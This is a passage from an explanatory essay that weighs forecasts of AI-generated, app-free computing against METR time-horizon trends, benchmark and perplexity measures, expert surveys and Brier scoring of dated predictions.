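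Anthropic charges a fifth less for Claude Fable 5.2 than it did for Fable 5.1, though one example isn't enough to tell how fast prices are falling. Ptacek expects that within a few years people will do everything they now do with the best models "instantaneously and for free". If that happens, people will no longer wait a minute or two for a generated page.

Many needs also arise only once. A couple planning their wedding may want a seating plan that keeps two uncles apart, puts the children near the door and fits 83 guests at 11 tables. They will never need that exact plan again, so N is 1 and a special program is worth writing only if that is the least work way to get the answer. Sometimes it will be, because a short program can check every rule exactly. The AI might then write the program, run it and delete it without the couple knowing.

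Deleting programs also has advantages, because old software needs repairs when the systems around it change, and attackers can search it for weaknesses. A program deleted after ten seconds needs no maintenance. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* found that code written by AI agents needed about as much maintenance overall as code written by people, although the amount varied greatly between projects.

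It may not matter to the user whether the AI keeps programs. If the woman says she wants the red shoes and they arrive two days later, she has received what she asked for without opening an app or seeing a page. The AI may still have used a checkout program that another AI wrote last year. Someone who cares only about the experience of using a computer could reasonably say the forecast had come true.

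The medium forecast requires more, because it says that at least 50 of the largest shops will have no programs of their own. Those shops have the strongest reasons to keep a program, because they repeat the same checkout millions of times and have to justify each charge afterwards. An AI that could run the checkout without a program could also write one, and after a few dozen purchases the program would probably be cheaper.

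## How far can a capability trend be extended?

A supporter of the on-demand forecast can accept everything said so far about the faults and prices of today's models, and answer that the models are improving fast. If a generated page takes a minute now, it may take a tenth of a second in 2035. This argument extends a trend into the future, so its strength depends on what the trend measures.

Forecasters mostly extend trends in three kinds of measurement. A benchmark score is the share of a fixed set of test questions that a model gets right. A task-length measure is the number of hours a person would need for the longest job that a model can usually complete. A summary index combines scores from many benchmarks into one number, as an IQ test does with scores on several kinds of puzzle.

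### The case for extending the trend

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems compiled by the research group Epoch AI. When Epoch launched the top tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). It also solved the tier's last problem that no earlier AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that its scores no longer distinguish the best models from one another.

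People who predicted that progress would stall have a poor record. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published the essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. He was right that models would keep making strange mistakes, but progress did not stall. AI models have since overturned several long-standing beliefs about algorithms.

Even people who expected fast progress have been too cautious. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at the AI testing organisation METR, gave a median forecast that by the end of the year the best AI would be able to complete software tasks that take a human 24 hours, up from about five. By early March a new model had already reached about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast felt much too conservative.

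### How METR measures the length of a task

METR's measure has become the most quoted trend in AI. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, skilled professionals first attempt most of the tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Their typical successful time becomes the length of the task. An AI then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve of roughly this form to the results:

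P = 1 / (1 + (T/H)^b)

P is the AI's chance of succeeding at a task that takes a person time T, and b sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When T equals H, P is one half, so H is the AI's 50% time horizon.

For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, H was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. These hours are the time the tasks take people, and AI agents usually finish much faster. The model can't necessarily do every 12-hour job an employer might give it, because METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear rules for success, and the people timed on them were new to the work, as a freelancer would be.

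A horizon at 50% reliability is also of little use for a checkout. If b is 0.6, for example, the formula gives Opus 4.6 an 80% horizon of about 1.2 hours. At 99.9%, the reliability that the weak forecast requires of product pages, the horizon is less than half a second. That last figure can't be trusted, because it lies so far outside the data. In a note for METR (2026), one of the original study's main authors estimates that measuring even a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks of each length.

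METR is also running out of hard tasks. It warned in May 2026 that its figures above 16 hours were unreliable, and in November it added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes these capabilities in the rest of its title as "getting harder to measure".

### One projection with two doubling times

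METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives several growth rates, depending on the starting year. The horizon has doubled every 196 days since 2019. For models released since 2023, the doubling time is 131 days (with an interval of 107 to 161), and for those released since 2024 it is 89 days. The choice of tasks also matters, because METR's older set gave a doubling time of 165 days since 2023.

If growth continues at a steady rate, a horizon that starts at H₀ and doubles every d days will after t days be

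H₀ × 2^(t/d)

The deadline for the weak forecast about web pages is the end of 2030, about 1,790 days after the release of Opus 4.6. That is enough time for 9.1 doublings at the slower rate and 13.7 at the faster one. The table gives the results in working years of 2,000 hours.

| Horizon in February 2026 | Doubling every 196 days | Doubling every 131 days |
|---|---|---|
| 5.3 hours | 1.5 years | 34 years |
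| 12 hours | 3.4 years | 78 years |
| 66 hours | 19 years | 430 years |

The highest figure in the table is nearly 300 times the lowest, although all the inputs come from the same set of tests. Most of the spread between the columns comes from a difference of only 65 days in the doubling time.

Other analysts have mostly confirmed METR's growth rate but cast doubt on the time horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the estimates of how long tasks take people, such as those caused by ignoring people who gave up. This changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but a systematic error in those estimates could shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3 either way. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which uses a different set of machine-learning tasks, finds a doubling time of 4.8 months, close to METR's recent figures, but puts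 Opus 4.6's horizon at about 38 hours, compared with METR's 12.

Nobody knows whether the rate itself will hold. *METR Time Horizons* attributes the recent rate, about a tenfold increase per year, to reinforcement learning, in which models practise tasks and get rewarded for success. Developers could increase spending on reinforcement learning very quickly while it was a small part of their budgets. Once it becomes a large part, they can increase that spending only as fast as the whole budget, so the rate may drop in 2026 or 2027.

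AI could also speed up its own development. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. METR would not have been surprised by any speedup from 1.3 to 3 times. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) points out that if such gains build on each other, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

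*(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* finds that several kinds of growth fit the data so far, so the data can't settle which curve to draw. METR's note illustrates how much this matters with a well-known forecasting model, which includes a number for how much easier or harder each doubling is than the one before. Changing that number alone can move the predicted arrival of an AI that automates programming from 2028 to 2050.

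### What the vertical axis measures

Extending a trend line assumes that equal steps up the chart mean equal gains in ability. Percentage scores don't fit this assumption, because they can't exceed 100%. FrontierMath scores rose by 92.6 points in 14 months, or 6.6 points a month, so a straight line would have taken them past 100% in October 2026.

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure is proportional to ability. The footballer Zinedine Zidane, for example, was far better than an ordinary professional, but he did not run ten times faster or kick ten times harder. We can rank footballers, but we can't say how many times better one is than another. Likewise, if ability were proportional to METR's time horizon, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 (about 5 hours) to 4.6 (about 12 hours) would be a bigger advance than everything AI had achieved before.

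A summary index has the same trouble. The Epoch Capabilities Index assumes that

score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. The S-shaped function σ turns the result into a score between 0 and 1. If α is 1, a model that scores 27% is one unit below the benchmark's difficulty and a model that scores 88% is two units above it, so the second is three units more capable. These units depend on the choice of σ, and another S-shaped function might fit the scores as well but give different gaps. AI progress looks fairly linear on this index but explosive on METR's chart of the same years.

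Task length can also be an uneven measure of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

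Despite these criticisms, the newer models still rank higher on the tests, and by any reasonable standard they are much better at them. But the criticisms weaken a claim such as "at this rate AI will be a thousand times more capable by 2030", because nobody has defined what is supposed to grow a thousandfold.

### Better at everything measured

Even if the trend continues until AI gets full marks on every test, that won't show it can do anything, because of how people choose test questions. Benchmark writers need to know the right answers, so almost every question has an answer that somebody could find. According to METR's note, benchmark developers mostly choose tasks that are just beyond today's models and that newer ones might manage within a year or two. No developer would include the question "Which socks did this customer put in her basket on Tuesday, given only her phone model?", so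 a model could score 100% on every benchmark without getting any closer to answering it.

Tests also favour work that a computer can mark. Developers can use any such task for reinforcement learning, so models improve fastest at these tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises METR's results on new tasks, including some that need human judgment. Models had to design new tests for AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. But they are improving at judgment tasks too. METR rated the designs of recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier were clearly below it.

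In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimates that when its researchers gave agents tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed 46% of them, up from 23% in March. Success rates by type of work ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares these workplace results with METR's trend. At 80% reliability, the task length implied by METR's chart was 33 times what OpenAI's data showed for the same models, and 41 times what Google's showed. Naam had to convert scores on Epoch's index into METR's hours, which adds error, and some of the tasks that employees set may have been impossible. But these problems probably don't explain a gap this large, so it is a good reason to expect an AI that does well on tests to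 do less well in a real workplace. AI still seems to be improving at workplace tasks, since the success rate in OpenAI's data doubled in seven months.

The differences are even larger outside programming. METR's note reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a screen and using it. It puts the horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, at about two minutes for making coffee in a real kitchen.

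### Strange intelligence

Some philosophers think this unevenness will last. Susan Schneider uses the term "savant systems" for AIs that far exceed people in some skills and fall below them in others. She doubts that AI must pass through a humanlike stage as it becomes more capable. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, go further and reject the idea of a single scale from less to more intelligent. Their definition of intelligence is close to Legg and Hutter's, but they think there is no correct way to decide how much each goal and environment should count.

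OpenAI's figures show how much a capability score can depend on the mix of tasks. In the same month, the same agents score 52% if monitoring tasks and serving-code tasks count equally, 74% if nine tasks in ten are monitoring, and 30% if nine in ten are serving code.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human intelligence "familiar" and AI's "strange", because AI reaches similar results by different methods and so fails in different places. For example, researchers can alter a photograph so slightly that people see no change, yet an image-recognition program gives it an absurd label. Critics have taken such errors as proof that the program understands nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that people fall for optical illusions, and that these mistakes would look just as foolish to a being that didn't make them. In their view, neither one bizarre failure nor one brilliant result, such as a high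 IQ score, shows whether an AI has general ability. The same AI might therefore prove a famous theorem and mislay a basket.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument does not rule out superintelligence. An AI that did better than people at every task would be more capable overall however anyone weighted the tasks, even without a single scale. They think such an AI is unlikely while AI and brains are built so differently. That is a guess about future machines, and the past two years should make anyone careful about naming a skill that AI will never acquire. Lewis also notes that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, which is some evidence for a rough common scale.

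### Perplexity as a yardstick

The lack of a good scale became a practical problem when OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Under their proposal of November 30, 2026, AI companies would agree on these limits and raise each one only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. Such an agreement needs a number that everyone can measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026).

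Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model gives a probability, p, to each token that actually comes next, and over N tokens

perplexity = 2^(−(1/N) × Σ log₂ p)

Suppose a text has two tokens, and the model gave the first a probability of 1/2 and the second 1/8. The model lacked one bit of information about the first token and three about the second, an average of two, so its perplexity is 2² = 4. This means that, on average, it was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better, but even a perfect predictor could not reach 1 on ordinary writing, because earlier words don't fully determine later ones. For example, they don't determine a stranger's phone number.

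The proposal is attractive because predicting text draws on knowledge of nearly every subject, and because perplexity, unlike a benchmark score, has no ceiling of 100%. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expects a limit on perplexity to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model better at doing things without improving its text prediction. Lewis compares prediction scores to human reaction times, which correlate with intelligence but are not proportional to it.

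Both companies have a commercial interest in which measure the industry adopts. Kaplan's objection still holds for the on-demand forecast. A shop cares whether the AI charges the right card, and you can't tell from an improvement in perplexity how much more often it will.

### Phones without apps

Some forecasters give a date without charting a trend. On Joe Rogan's podcast in October 2025, Elon Musk said that the phone of the future would be an "edge node for AI inference", a device that mainly runs AI and displays what it generates. According to 华尔街见闻's *马斯克：未来手机没有App、没有操作系统*, he predicted that apps and traditional operating systems would gradually disappear over five to six years. People would tell the phone what they want, and AI on the phone and on remote servers would generate the video and images live. That puts the deadline between late 2030 and late 2031.

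Mark Gurman, who covers Apple for Bloomberg, made a milder prediction on December 6, 2026. He expects AI agents to displace many touch-based apps "soon", except those for video, games, cameras and other uses that need a picture. He says traditional apps won't disappear tomorrow, but calls the grid of app icons a relic. In a joking response, *I'll Eat My HomeView*, the blogger Stephen Hackett (2026) promises to do what the title says if most people think of the iPhone as a relic in five years.

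Hackett could win even if Gurman is right. Gurman was writing about icons, notifications and switching between apps, and people might give up all of these while still liking their iPhones. Musk's forecast has a loophole too, because some program on the phone must still allocate memory and run the radio. His supporters could say that the operating system had gone, while his critics could point out that this program does the same job.

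People have been predicting the end of the web browser since at least 1997. In March of that year, a *Wired* cover story by Kevin Kelly and Gary Wolf told readers to kiss their browsers goodbye. They expected web pages to give way to "push" services, which send people material they haven't requested. In 2010 the magazine declared the web dead, this time because of apps. Apps did take over much of what people do on phones, but people kept using browsers. Sims reports in *Microsoft predicts AI will make web browsers and search engines obsolete* that Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman made a similar prediction in December 2024. He said AI assistants could replace browsers and search engines within three to five years, which means by some time between December 2027 and December 2029.

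Software sometimes disappears. In April 2010 Steve Jobs wrote that Flash, then the usual way to play video on websites, was no longer necessary. He was right, though Adobe supported it until the end of 2020. Flash fell out of use because browsers began to play video without it, so one program took over another's work. Musk is predicting that the work will no longer need a separate program, which is rarer.

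### What the expert surveys asked

The answers in expert surveys depend heavily on the question, though surveys seem a safer guide than one person's forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute polled a panel in April and May 2026 and published the results in June as *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. It asked when an AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile (better than nine in ten of their colleagues) in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047.

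The experts were also told to assume that this happens by 2100. An expert who thinks there is a 60% chance of that, and gives 2050 as the median date, therefore sees only a 30% chance of it happening by 2050.

Lifland and colleagues, who run the AI Futures Project, sound far more confident. In November 2026 all of them expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless people deliberately slow progress down. They mean, roughly, that a company would rather depend entirely on AI researchers than on the world's best human team working without AI. Some of the 20-year gap arises because their forecast covers one occupation, while the institute's question covers hundreds. Some arises because the panel answered before the autumn's mathematical results and METR's report on Anthropic. The rest is disagreement about how quickly progress in AI research spreads to other work.

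Neither group was asked whether a superintelligent AI could do anything on demand. An AI could outperform 90% of accountants and still keep a ledger, as good accountants do.

### How to score a dated prediction

A forecast is worth arguing about once it has a date, a test that outsiders can observe, a base rate (how often similar things have happened) and a statement of what would change the forecaster's mind. Here is one way to fill these in for Musk's phone.

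| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date | October 31, 2031 |
| Test | At least five of the world's ten best-selling phones come without apps and cannot install any |
| Base rate | Smartphones first outsold simpler mobile phones in 2013, six years after the first iPhone |
| What would change the estimate | A major manufacturer puts such a phone on sale by the end of 2028 |

Even the smartphone, which people wanted badly, took six years on the market to reach half of sales. Musk's phone has less than five years left, and there is no product yet. A critic might therefore give Musk's forecast a 3% chance at first. Suppose the critic thinks a launch by 2028 is ten times as likely if Musk is right as if he is wrong. A launch by then would multiply the odds by ten, from 3:97 to 30:97, and raise the estimate to about 24%.

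When the date arrives, the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, shows how well each forecaster did:

(p − o)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If the phones still have apps, a supporter who said 90% scores 0.81 and a critic who said 3% scores 0.0009. If the apps are gone, the supporter scores 0.01 and the critic 0.94. One result can be luck, so a fair comparison averages the scores over many forecasts. Musk, Gurman and Hackett would each have to give a probability before anyone could include them in the comparison.
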